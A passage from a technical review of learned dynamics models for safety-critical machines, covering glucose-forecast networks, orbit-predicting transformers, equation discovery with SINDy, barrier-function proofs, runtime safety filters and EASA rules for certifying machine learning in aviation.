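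*Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on networks trained for 25 real patients in two groups. A rule that repeats the latest glucose reading predicted glucose one and two hours ahead more accurately than any of the networks. That rule ignores insulin, so low forecast error is very weak evidence that a model can guide treatment.

Ibrahim and colleagues then penalized the networks during training whenever more insulin raised the predicted glucose or more carbohydrate lowered it. The penalty changed the networks' average response to insulin from the wrong direction to the right one. The networks trained without the penalty responded wrongly even though they received estimates of active insulin and unabsorbed carbohydrate, so the filter that worked for Prendin and colleagues' patient may not be enough for others. Ibrahim and colleagues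 present their test only as a first screen because it checks the direction of the response, not its size or timing.

These tests require knowing the right answer, and the direction of insulin's effect is easier to know than its details. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) describes a model that predicts a rise in glucose after insulin at lower doses and a fall at higher doses. The paper warns against reading this as cause and effect, because only about a third of correction doses were isolated from other events.

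*Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* notes that small biases in a model may look acceptable under past treatment rules but lead to unsafe control when doses are chosen in a new way.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

The glucose networks had typical errors of 20 to 30 mg/dL, which leaves open whether a much more accurate model would have to learn the right relation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million weights and predicted the next positions of the planets and their star. On new solar systems its $R^2$ was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

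Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. They trained it further on the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

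They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

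A network can predict orbits without a law of force because a planet that moves freely around a star follows an ellipse. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simplified orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. They then searched each network for physical quantities using a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values fitted to match a known quantity. With two past positions, the probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the shape of the ellipse.

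The networks with the longer history also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have favoured the one that represented force less accurately. This may not matter for a planet, but a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its old ellipse, while the law of gravity still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would cope better with new situations.

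Liu and colleagues also attribute part of the original result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't measure distances accurately enough to compute forces from them.

### Did the test erase the physics?

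In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training damaged what the orbit network had learned. They repeated the experiment and put a linear probe on the network before any extra training. On new solar systems, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After extra training on forces, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. A linear probe on the raw input data reached 0.45, so the original network had made the force easier to extract with a linear probe.

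They attribute the damage to the small data set used for the extra training, in which every star had the same mass. The network could fit these examples without tracking speed and distance, and its internal values became less closely related to both. This is a less obvious explanation for the strange formulas that Vafa and colleagues obtained after training a model on 10,000 solar systems.

Extra training during a test can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. A linear probe found almost no information about the gas's internal energy in them, with a correlation of about 0.2. After extra training on that energy, the correlation rose to 0.71 because the network had learned to predict the energy during the test.

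Vafa and colleagues point out that a network may contain several descriptions of a system, and that even a successful probe can't show which one the network uses to make predictions. Researchers could test this by changing the internal values that represent the force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes as Newton's law requires.

A model that predicts one physical quantity accurately may still get others wrong. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) gave a neural network that predicts orbits extra information about the distances and relative motion between bodies. Its squared position error fell by about two thirds, but its predicted angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more than before.

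None of these orbit networks received commands, so the studies do not directly test whether a network learns the effect of a command. They show that near-perfect predictions are compatible with more than one internal description, and that two reasonable ways of examining a network can lead to opposite conclusions. Video models may be even harder to examine, since *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that the models it studied spread information about motion over many internal values.

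### Discovering an equation with SINDy

Instead of examining a network after training, an engineer can have a program learn a short equation. SINDy, which stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, does this on the assumption that only a few terms matter. Take the motorised pendulum from the start, with a one-metre rod, a one-kilogram weight and light friction:

$$\dot\omega = -9.81\sin\theta - 0.1\,\omega + u .$$

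An engineer who doesn't know this equation could recover it as follows:

1. Drive the motor with varied torques, including some that swing the pendulum right over the top, and log $\theta$, $\omega$ and $u$.
2. Estimate the acceleration $\dot\omega$ at each tick from the change in $\omega$.
3. Choose a library of terms that might appear, such as $1, \theta, \omega, \theta^2, \theta\omega, \omega^2, \theta^3, \sin\theta$ and $u$, and calculate each one at every tick.
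4. Use least squares to find the coefficients that best reproduce the acceleration.
5. Set every coefficient smaller than some threshold, say 0.05, to zero, fit the remaining ones again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

The last step matters because ordinary least squares would give almost every term a small coefficient. *Discovering Dynamical Laws for Speech Gestures* notes that such a model is probably overfitted.

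If the method works, the engineer gets three terms to check. The coefficient of $u$ is positive, so the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction of its torque at every angle and speed. The friction term opposes the motion, as it should. The coefficient of $\sin\theta$ is $-g/l$, which gives a rod length of one metre that the engineer can check by measuring the rod.

### How noise and missing terms mislead

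The acceleration in step 2 is sensitive to noise. If each reading of $\omega$ has a typical error of 0.01 radians per second and the ticks are 0.01 seconds apart, the estimated acceleration has a typical error of 1.4 radians per second squared. At a speed of 1 radian per second, friction contributes only 0.1 radians per second squared. A long log averages out much of the noise, but if the estimated friction coefficient is still 0.04 instead of 0.1, the threshold removes friction from the model. The model then predicts that the pendulum will swing forever, although the real one loses half its swing about every 14 seconds. *Algorithmic discovery of dynamic models from infectious disease data* therefore recommends estimating derivatives with a method that suits the level of noise.

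A missing term can do more damage. Suppose that the library has no sine and the engineer logs only swings of up to 1 radian, or 57 degrees, on either side. Over this range the best cubic fit to the pull of gravity is

$$-9.79\,\theta + 1.55\,\theta^3,$$

which is never wrong by more than about 0.01 radians per second squared. Yet beyond about 144 degrees it has the wrong sign, so that gravity pushes the pendulum up instead of pulling it down. A controller that used this equation to balance the pendulum upright would expect gravity to help.

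Adding the sine to the library doesn't necessarily fix this. The cubic and the sine are almost identical on small swings, so a little noise can determine which one the method keeps. To tell them apart, the engineer needs an experiment with larger swings.

*Ensemble-SINDy* calls the choice of library crucial and warns that there is no guarantee the library can describe the true system. The paper suggests starting with simple terms and adding more until the model is both short and accurate. The cubic model would meet both criteria on the small swings.

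Machines described by many quantities also need very large libraries. The pendulum's three quantities give 20 polynomial terms up to the third power, but 60 quantities, a plausible number for a humanoid robot, give 39,711. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators* says that SINDy is guaranteed in theory to recover the coefficients from enough samples but scales poorly to problems of this size.

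### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression, which Vafa and colleagues used on the orbit network, doesn't need a fixed list of terms. A common version imitates evolution. It starts with random formulas built from the variables, constants and operations such as addition and sine. It scores each formula by its error plus a penalty for length, keeps the best, and makes new ones by changing or combining their parts. For the pendulum, it might start with $u - \theta$, multiply $\theta$ by a constant to get $u - 9\theta$, and later replace $\theta$ with $\sin\theta$. Symbolic regression can find forms that a SINDy library would probably not include, but the search is slower and may miss the right formula.

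An engineer can apply the search to measurements of the machine or to a trained network's predictions. A formula found from predictions describes the network, which may be wrong about the machine. The search returns its best formula even if no short one fits well, so the double cosine from the orbit study is weak evidence that the network calculated cosines of masses. More likely, the network's force predictions followed no simple law.

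### Should a safe model have to be interpretable?

Many engineers argue that people should be able to understand any model that safety depends on. Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning*, write that "we cannot trust the probabilities of a model that we do not understand". They point out that people can correct a chatbot's mistake afterwards, but a powerful robot's mistake can kill someone immediately. Zhang (2025), in *On the Certification of Deep Learning-based Dynamical System Identification*, raises a similar concern about black-box models where trust is critical.

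One practical benefit is that a person can see when a model has the sign of an effect wrong. In the glucose studies, SHAP exposed a fault that did not show in the error figures. But Namazi and Shakeri found the same kind of fault by changing the dose, without explaining how the models worked. Such a test is easy to run because it is done in software, but it covers only the states someone tries, whereas a single term $+u$ in an equation fixes the sign everywhere. For some networks, a proof can also establish the sign everywhere, as with the small network whose slope an engineer can bound for every valve opening.

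An equation also lets an engineer state where the model stops working. Anyone who knows that gravity pulls a pendulum down can calculate that the cubic fails beyond 144 degrees, but few people could find such a limit from a network's thousands of weights. However, the limit isn't marked in the equation, and someone without that knowledge might trust the equation more because it looks like physics.

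Interpretability should also make faults easier to trace. Sivaranjani and colleagues suggest building properties such as energy conservation into networks so that engineers can explain a failure as a violation of one of them. This is plausible, but the studies here offer little evidence for it because none investigates a real accident. Engineers can also sometimes find a fault without looking inside the model. Tian and colleagues traced their planner's failures on the Wall task to mislabelled positions in the training data, although the model was an opaque network.

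The main objection is that explanations can be wrong. SHAP, for example, can credit an input that the network ignores. Suppose a network ignores insulin and predicts that glucose will rise 1 mg/dL for every gram of carbohydrate, and the person always takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams. The meal can be calculated from the dose, so revealing the dose first moves the average prediction to its final value, and revealing it second changes nothing. SHAP averages over both orders and gives insulin half the credit for the rise. An engineer might conclude that the network has the sign of insulin's effect wrong, when it doesn't use insulin at all.

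Some versions of SHAP avoid this by treating the inputs as independent, but they rely on the network's predictions for combinations it has rarely seen, such as a large dose without a meal. Prendin and colleagues warn that SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs and can't establish cause and effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* adds that correlated inputs and time delays make such explanations harder to interpret. For the orbit network, the two methods disagreed so strongly that a regulator could have approved or rejected the network depending on which method the developer chose.

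Critics can also argue that expert-designed models are less transparent than they look. Arriaga and colleagues note that many sets of physical parameters can explain the same observation. For example, the free swing of a frictionless pendulum reveals only the ratio $g/l$. Mass doesn't affect that motion, so the data can't show how strongly a motor will accelerate the pendulum, even though the equation is correct.

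This objection is weaker than it seems, because the engineer can see the gap in the equation. The mass appears only in the motor's term, so the experiment needs some motor torque. Prendin and colleagues' raw-input network had a similar gap in its data, but the gap did not show in its error figures.

Before a controller relies on a model, someone should establish the direction and approximate size of each command's effect across the operating domain. The studies support this requirement better than the broader one of full interpretability. A short equation makes the effects easier to establish, but a systematic test or a proof can also establish them. In every case, the evidence has to include commands that varied independently of the conditions that usually prompt them. For example, if a patient never takes insulin without eating, neither a readable equation nor a thorough explanation of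 a network can recover insulin's separate effect from the log alone.

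## Formal proofs and runtime safeguards

Unlike a test, a formal proof can cover every state in a region, and for some neural dynamics models it can establish an upper bound on the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. Runtime safeguards check individual predictions or commands while the machine is operating and intervene when one looks dangerous.

### Barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function $B$ gives every state a danger score. It must meet four conditions:

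- $B$ is never negative.
- At every permitted starting state, $B$ is at most $\eta$.
- At every unsafe state, $B$ is at least 1.
- From every safe state, the expected score one step later is at most $c$ higher than the present score.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $N$ steps is then at most $\eta + cN$. If each run halts as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average score starts at $\eta$ or less and rises by at most $c$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $\eta + cN$. Every halted run has a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so the share of halted runs can't exceed the average score.

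With $\eta = 0.01$, $c = 0.0005$ and $N = 100$, the bound is $0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06$, or 6 percent. The conditions concern only single steps, so checking them does not require following the network's predictions through all 100 steps.

However, the bound grows with every step. A controller that runs at 100 steps per second takes 360,000 steps in an hour. To keep the bound at 1 percent for an hour, $c$ would have to be below 3 in 100 million, even with $\eta = 0$.

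### When the plant differs from the model

Suppose that an engineer has proved the 6 percent bound for a neural model, but the real plant's next state can differ from the model's by up to 0.001. If $B$ changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between states, this difference can add 0.002 to the score at each step. The value of $c$ rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025, and the bound becomes

$$0.01 + 0.0025 \times 100 = 0.26 .$$

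A one-step error of 0.001 raises the bound from 6 to 26 percent. After about 400 steps, the bound exceeds 100 percent and no longer guarantees anything.

The original proof is still correct, but it applies only to the model. Extending it to the plant requires a bound on the model's one-step error at every state in the safe region, which is the same worst-case figure that the compounding-error bound requires.

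A safe property built into the model may not hold for the real machine. Drgoňa and colleagues describe models that predict by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a matrix, which is constructed so that the numbers' overall size always shrinks. Such a model can't predict runaway motion, so its predictions will be wrong if the real machine tends to fall over.

### Proving safety for a trained network

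An early method for neural dynamics models comes from Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*. Each of their networks predicts how a system and its controller behave together, with some random noise added to every prediction. The method has three steps:

1. A program divides the safe region into cells.
2. In each cell, it computes two linear functions, one always above the network's output and one always below.
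3. An optimiser searches for a polynomial $B$ that meets the four conditions for every function between those limits, and makes $\eta + cN$ as small as it can.

The optimiser guarantees that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1^2$.

The table gives some of the results. The wheeled robot has to stay in a lane, and the two-link arm must not swing too high.

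| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Cells | Proved probability of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 120 | 0.995 | 5 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6 minutes |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.599 | 3.7 hours |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.384 | 6.7 hours |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 2.9 hours |
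| Two-link arm | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.088 | 26 minutes |

A low figure means only that the method could not prove a higher one, and the system may still be safe. Smaller cells tighten the linear limits and raise the figure, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten divisions per variable give 100 cells for the pendulum and a million for the two-link arm. Deeper networks generally got lower figures with the same cells.

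The published figures match the formula only for a horizon of one step. In one pendulum test with looser limits, $c$ was 0.531 and the proved probability was 0.468, which would fall below zero with a second step. Even for the best pendulum result in the table, with $c = 0.005$, the proved probability would be only about 50 percent over 100 steps.

A master's thesis by ten Voorde (2024), *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, shows more clearly how much such methods underestimate safety. It divides the states of a simulated cart and pendulum into 25,600 cells and bounds the probability of moving from one cell to another. The task was to reach a target region within two seconds without leaving the permitted range. The method certified none of the low-speed starting cells at the 95 percent level, but from many of them the network succeeded in at least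 95 percent of sampled runs, and often in every run.

The simulated cart and pendulum succeeded from almost the same starting cells as the network, which suggests that a guarantee for the network would roughly hold for the simulated system too. But this evidence comes from sampled runs, so it does not prove that a guarantee for the model carries over to the plant.

### Newer proof methods

Many recent methods train a second network as the barrier function, but training doesn't ensure that this network meets the conditions everywhere. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) therefore calls for formal verification of learned certificates. Its method searches for counterexamples (states where a condition fails) and uses them to refine the learned dynamics.

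Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) combine training and verification in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. Their training error covers whole sets of states instead of individual examples, so an error of zero proves that the certificate is valid. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) starts from an already trained certificate and tries to extract a set of states that the system provably never leaves. It requires both the certificate and the dynamics to be piecewise-linear networks, because combining them then gives another piecewise-linear network.

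Computing time has also fallen. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) compared their software with existing tools on more than 30 case studies. It was up to 10,000 times faster than its closest competitor and could handle more state variables. But if computing time were proportional to the number of cells, a 10,000-fold speed-up alone would allow cells only about 4.6 times narrower for a six-variable system.

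### Bounding the model's error

A faster proof about the model still doesn't show how far the model's predictions are from the machine's actual behaviour. One way to address this is to base the certificate on data from the machine itself. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a certificate on a finite number of recorded trajectories and gives a probabilistic guarantee for new ones. Such a guarantee holds only if the new trajectories come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

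In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025) use a model but allow for uncertainty about it. They draw many possible models that fit the data, construct a barrier certificate from some and test it on others. If the certificate passes, it holds for the true system with high probability, provided that the true system lies in the model set, which here means that its dynamics are polynomial.

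Another approach bounds the error using the distance to the nearest measurement. Suppose the true function and the model both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, and the model is exact at every measured state. At a distance $d$ from the nearest measurement, each function differs from their shared value there by at most $Ld$, so the error is at most $2Ld$. With $L = 1$, keeping the error below 0.001 requires a measurement within 0.0005 of every state. The safe region of the pendulum in the table extends 12 degrees to either side, with speeds up to 1 radian per second. Covering it this densely would take more than a million evenly spread measurements.

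In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) obtain tighter bounds by ending the network with splines, which are smooth curves anchored at selected training points. The bound is smallest at these points and generally grows away from them. They tested how much the bound depends on $L$ by training on noisy samples of $10\cos x$. The network's typical error was about 0.58 in each case.

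| Value of $L$ used | Average error bound | True values outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| Half | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| One tenth | 0.52 | 44.5% |

The bound was reliable only when it was about 15 times the typical error, and Ataei and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.5 percent to noise in the data. Measurements can set a minimum for $L$ when two nearby states have very different outcomes, but they can't rule out a steeper change between measured states, so $L$ has to come from physics or another source.

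When the assumption holds, such a bound can cover events missing from the data. In another test, Ataei and colleagues left the middle of the input range out of the data, where the true function had a bump 10 units high. Their bound contained the true value throughout the gap for all five functions they tried, while two neural methods that estimate uncertainty statistically missed it in 54 to 98 percent of the gap. Their bound averaged between 7 and 37 units, so a controller that respected it would have to be very cautious.

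### Ensembles and novelty scores

While a machine is running, its controller needs a warning when an individual prediction may be wrong. A common warning is disagreement within an ensemble, as in the offline training of the walking robot. This method depends on the copies of the model making different mistakes where data are scarce, but they may share the same mistake. Ataei and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks on six public data sets, such as measurements of concrete strength. With two inputs per prediction, the true value fell outside the ensemble's bounds in 28 to 45 percent of cases.

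A novelty score can be as simple as the distance to the nearest recorded examples. Another version, flow matching, uses a second network trained on how the recorded examples are distributed. Both rely on the assumption that a prediction is probably right if it resembles the recorded examples.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, show how this assumption fails when a model's predictions respond too weakly to commands. In their example, a model of a simulated vehicle learns from collision-free recordings. Every recorded driver near the obstacle steers away from it, so the data contain little variety in steering there, and the model learns that steering hardly affects the vehicle's movement. If a controller then steers towards the obstacle, the model's prediction is badly wrong but looks familiar, because it is much the same movement as in the safe recordings.

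Suppose a command differs by $d$ from a recorded one whose result the model predicts exactly. If this difference moves the true next state by at least $md$ and the predicted one by at most $\ell d$, the prediction error is at least $(m-\ell)d$. With $m = 1$, $\ell = 0.1$ and $d = 0.5$, the error is at least 0.45, but the prediction moves by at most 0.05. The novelty score depends only on the predicted state, so a detector that tolerates a shift of 0.05 will accept the command.

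Yu and colleagues correct this during training with the penalty

$$\max\!\left(0,\; g - \left\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\right\|^2\right),$$

where $F$ is the predicted next state, $u$ the command and $g$ a chosen minimum sensitivity. They apply it only where the recordings are dense. The penalty makes the prediction respond to commands but does not ensure that the response is correct.

They then used the scores to filter random commands. If a command's score was too high, the filter replaced it with the lowest-scoring alternative, except for the ensemble on the real robot, where it used a method that looks further ahead. The robot moved at 0.5 metres per second and had learned from an hour of collision-free driving. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

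| Score | Simulation, ordinary model | Simulation, corrected model | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to recorded examples | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The correction helped every score, but the choice of score mattered more in most cases. The perfect result on the robot comes from 50 trials, so at 95 percent confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

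The gains were smaller on a task in which a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 trials, the arm failed 24.3 percent of the time without a filter, 19.6 percent with a filter based on the ordinary model and 15.0 percent with one based on the corrected model. Even the better filter prevented fewer than half of the failures. Random commands are also an easier test than optimised ones, because a planner can search for errors that look familiar, as it did in the earlier experiments.

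### Conformal prediction and adaptive shielding

Conformal prediction sets the threshold for a warning score using a calibration set, which contains examples the model did not train on. Suppose an engineer records 99 prediction errors on this set and sorts them by size. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so there is at least a 95 percent chance that it will not exceed the 95th-smallest recorded error. This method works for any model, though a very inaccurate one will have a large threshold.

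The method assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A planner breaks this assumption when it chooses commands unlike those in the calibration set. Even if the assumption holds, a threshold on a novelty score only limits how often the filter rejects familiar commands. As Yu and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that the filter will reject dangerous ones.

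Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, let both the model and the threshold change during operation. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed neural functions, and the robot recalculates the weights from its recent motion. This resembles the way Neural-Fly updates its wind coefficients. When the robot comes near a hazard, a shield works as follows:

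1. It draws several possible actions from the robot's policy.
2. It predicts the next state for each action.
3. It subtracts twice the current error threshold from the predicted clearance, to allow for errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard.
4. It picks at random from the best actions whose remaining clearance is positive. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest value.

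With a predicted clearance of 5 centimetres and an error threshold of 2, an action has 1 centimetre left and passes.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta + \epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance that an error exceeds the threshold and $\epsilon$ allows for steps at which no safe action is available. They set $\delta$ to 2 percent, so even if a safe action always exists, the theorem permits an average of up to 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. The theorem also assumes that errors exceed the threshold no more than 2 percent of the time, which may not hold under new conditions.

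Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity changed between runs. They scaled these properties by factors of 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and by factors outside that range (0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5) in the final tests. Together with a training penalty for risky actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden properties. The shield's full check ran on 7 to 29 percent of steps, depending on the task, and the complete method took 5 to 45 percent longer per run than the unshielded policy. Kwon and colleagues warn that users may trust the shield's probabilistic guarantees in conditions where the assumptions fail.

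### Safety filters and backup controllers

The shield is one kind of safety filter, and another kind calculates the smallest change that makes a proposed command safe. Ataei and colleagues tested this second kind on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among other moving cars. A planner proposed commands without accounting for the other cars, and the filter adjusted them, leaving a margin for the learned model's error bound. At the lowest level of acceleration noise, replacing an earlier error bound with the new one reduced collisions from 1.8 to 1.1 percent of trials. This is a drop from about eight collisions to five in 450 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. The car also got stuck more often, in 3.5 percent of trials instead of 2.8.

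*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such filters need a sufficiently accurate dynamics model and someone to define the unsafe states in advance. A filter that only prevents collisions, for example, can't recognise that handing someone a knife may be dangerous.

The second assumption fails in the earlier example of the motorised arm. A filter that uses the same model as the planner will also overestimate how well the brakes work, so it will approve the late braking and the arm will hit the barrier.

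A backup controller can avoid relying on the planner's model. It is a simple controller that engineers have verified separately, and a monitor switches to it when the main controller might soon make a safe stop impossible. For the arm, the backup is full braking. Suppose that engineers have established that full torque changes the speed by at least 2.5 and at most 4.5 radians per second every second. At 2 radians per second, the arm then needs at most

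$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 2.5} = 0.8$$

radians to stop. The monitor must also allow for one more tick under the planner's command. In a tick of 0.01 seconds, the planner could at worst move the arm 0.02 radians closer and raise its speed to 2.045 radians per second, from which stopping takes up to 0.836 radians. The monitor therefore starts the backup once the barrier is within about 0.857 radians. Before that point, the planner may send any command within the motor's limits, because the arm can still stop after the next tick.

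This argument holds for any neural network in the planner. It assumes that the position and speed measurements are accurate, that the two motor limits hold, and that a stopped arm is safe. The real arm brakes earlier than necessary, because it slows by 3 radians per second every second and so needs only 0.67 radians to stop.

A backup can also intervene only in the states that need correction. After their proofs, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues calculated corrective commands for the cells where the danger score could rise too fast. For the four-variable wheeled robot in the table, these commands raised the proved probability of safety from 0.384 to 0.951. For one pendulum network, corrections were needed in only 24 percent of 480 cells. But the method requires knowing how a correction changes the state, and the proof again covers the neural model, not a physical robot.

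### Do safeguards make interpretability unnecessary?

The arm with a separate brake monitor supports this claim best, because its engineers need to understand the motor's limits but not the planner's network. Kim and colleagues argue more generally for keeping safety enforcement separate from a robot's large pretrained models, so that errors in those models can't disable it. Formal proofs also support the claim to some extent, because a program can bound a network's output even if no one can interpret its weights.

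However, the filter also needs a trustworthy model. The shield of Kwon and colleagues and the filters of Yu and colleagues rely on neural predictions, so an engineer who can't interpret the planner's network may not be able to interpret the filter's either. Yu and colleagues improved their filters by examining what the model had learned about commands, which is a limited form of interpretability. An independent filter avoids this problem only if its model is simple enough to check or has a proven error bound.

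The machine also needs a safe state it can reach in time. A slow arm can stop, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and a drone that switches off its rotors will crash. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove a dose it has already given. In such cases the backup has to keep controlling the system, so it needs a model of how the system will respond.

The claim is therefore most plausible for machines that can stop simply and reliably. It is weakest for fast machines that balance or make frequent contact, where engineers have the most reason to use a neural model and where a simple, verified backup is hardest to build.

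## What safety standards and regulators accept

Suppose an electric air taxi lands using the method in *Neural Lander*. A network predicts the extra lift close to the ground, and the flight controller subtracts the prediction from the thrust it would otherwise command. Before the aircraft can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to certify it, and the usual procedure assumes that people wrote the software.

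### How conventional certification works

Engineers first list the ways each function can fail and grade each failure by its worst effect. On large passenger aircraft, the grade sets the highest acceptable rate for that failure and a design assurance level (DAL), which determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software and electronics. The last column of the table shows the limits that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets for learned components in its 2024 guidance.

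| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, with many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours | Refused for now |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | Refused for now |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or much extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Open to application |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Open to application |

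Suppose the air taxi is 2 metres above the ground and descending at 1 metre per second. If the network overestimates the extra lift by half the aircraft's weight and nothing corrects the error in time, the aircraft hits the ground at about 4.5 metres per second. That could seriously injure the passengers, so engineers would probably assign the function to level A or B.

Engineers write requirements for the aircraft's software, for example that the controller must compensate for ground effect to within 2 percent of the aircraft's weight. They divide each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each. Reviewers check that every piece of code traces back to a requirement, and testers check that their tests run all of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace,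 notes that present standards assume explicit, traceable behaviour that deterministic tests can verify.

The failure rates in the table apply to whole systems, and engineers calculate them mainly from hardware failure rates. They don't calculate a rate for software mistakes. They couldn't measure one at level A either, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion per flight hour would take about 3 billion flight hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. They rely on the traceable process instead. At level C, the same test would take 300,000 hours, which 100 aircraft could complete by flying 3,000 hours each.

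### What breaks when behaviour comes from data

The air taxi's engineers can still write the 2 percent requirement, but they can't divide it into smaller requirements that match parts of the network. No single weight is responsible for low heights or for gusts. So a reviewer can't find a missing case by reading the design, as they could when reading ordinary code that lacked an instruction for a tailwind.

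Code coverage, which measures how much of the software the tests have run, also stops being useful for neural networks. A hand-written program might have a separate branch for heights below one metre, and if no test flies that low, the coverage tool reports the gap. A network typically does the same calculations at every height, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can give 100 percent coverage.

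Engineers also have to convert the trained network to run on a small flight computer, which changes the network. Compression greatly increased planning failures in one of the models Jia and colleagues tested, so results from the training computer may not hold on the flight computer.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE described these gaps in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development methods are not enough on their own.

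### EASA's guidance

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning. It is not law, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects. In place of line-by-line tracing it relies on "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. The air taxi's engineers would have to do the following, among much else:

1. Define the operating domain, such as the range of heights, descent speeds, winds and aircraft weights.
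2. Collect data that represent this domain, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
3. Give a numerical bound on how well the model will perform on new data.
4. Show that its predictions are stable throughout the domain and robust in adverse conditions.
5. Show that converting the network for the flight computer did not harm its behaviour.
6. Give the system a way to indicate how confident it is in each output, and decide which data it must record for later safety checks.

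For a flight controller, the third objective provides less assurance than it appears to, because bounds on performance with new data usually cover only average error under training conditions. The guarantees discussed earlier require a bound on the largest error at any relevant state. The sixth objective is hard to meet with present methods. In Singh's audit of the walking robot, for example, disagreement between copies of the model underestimated the error by a factor of 7 to 42.

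EASA says it will initially refuse learned components containing level A or B items, even if they meet all the objectives, because experience is limited and nobody has yet found accepted ways to meet some of the hardest ones. It plans to revisit this limit as experience grows.

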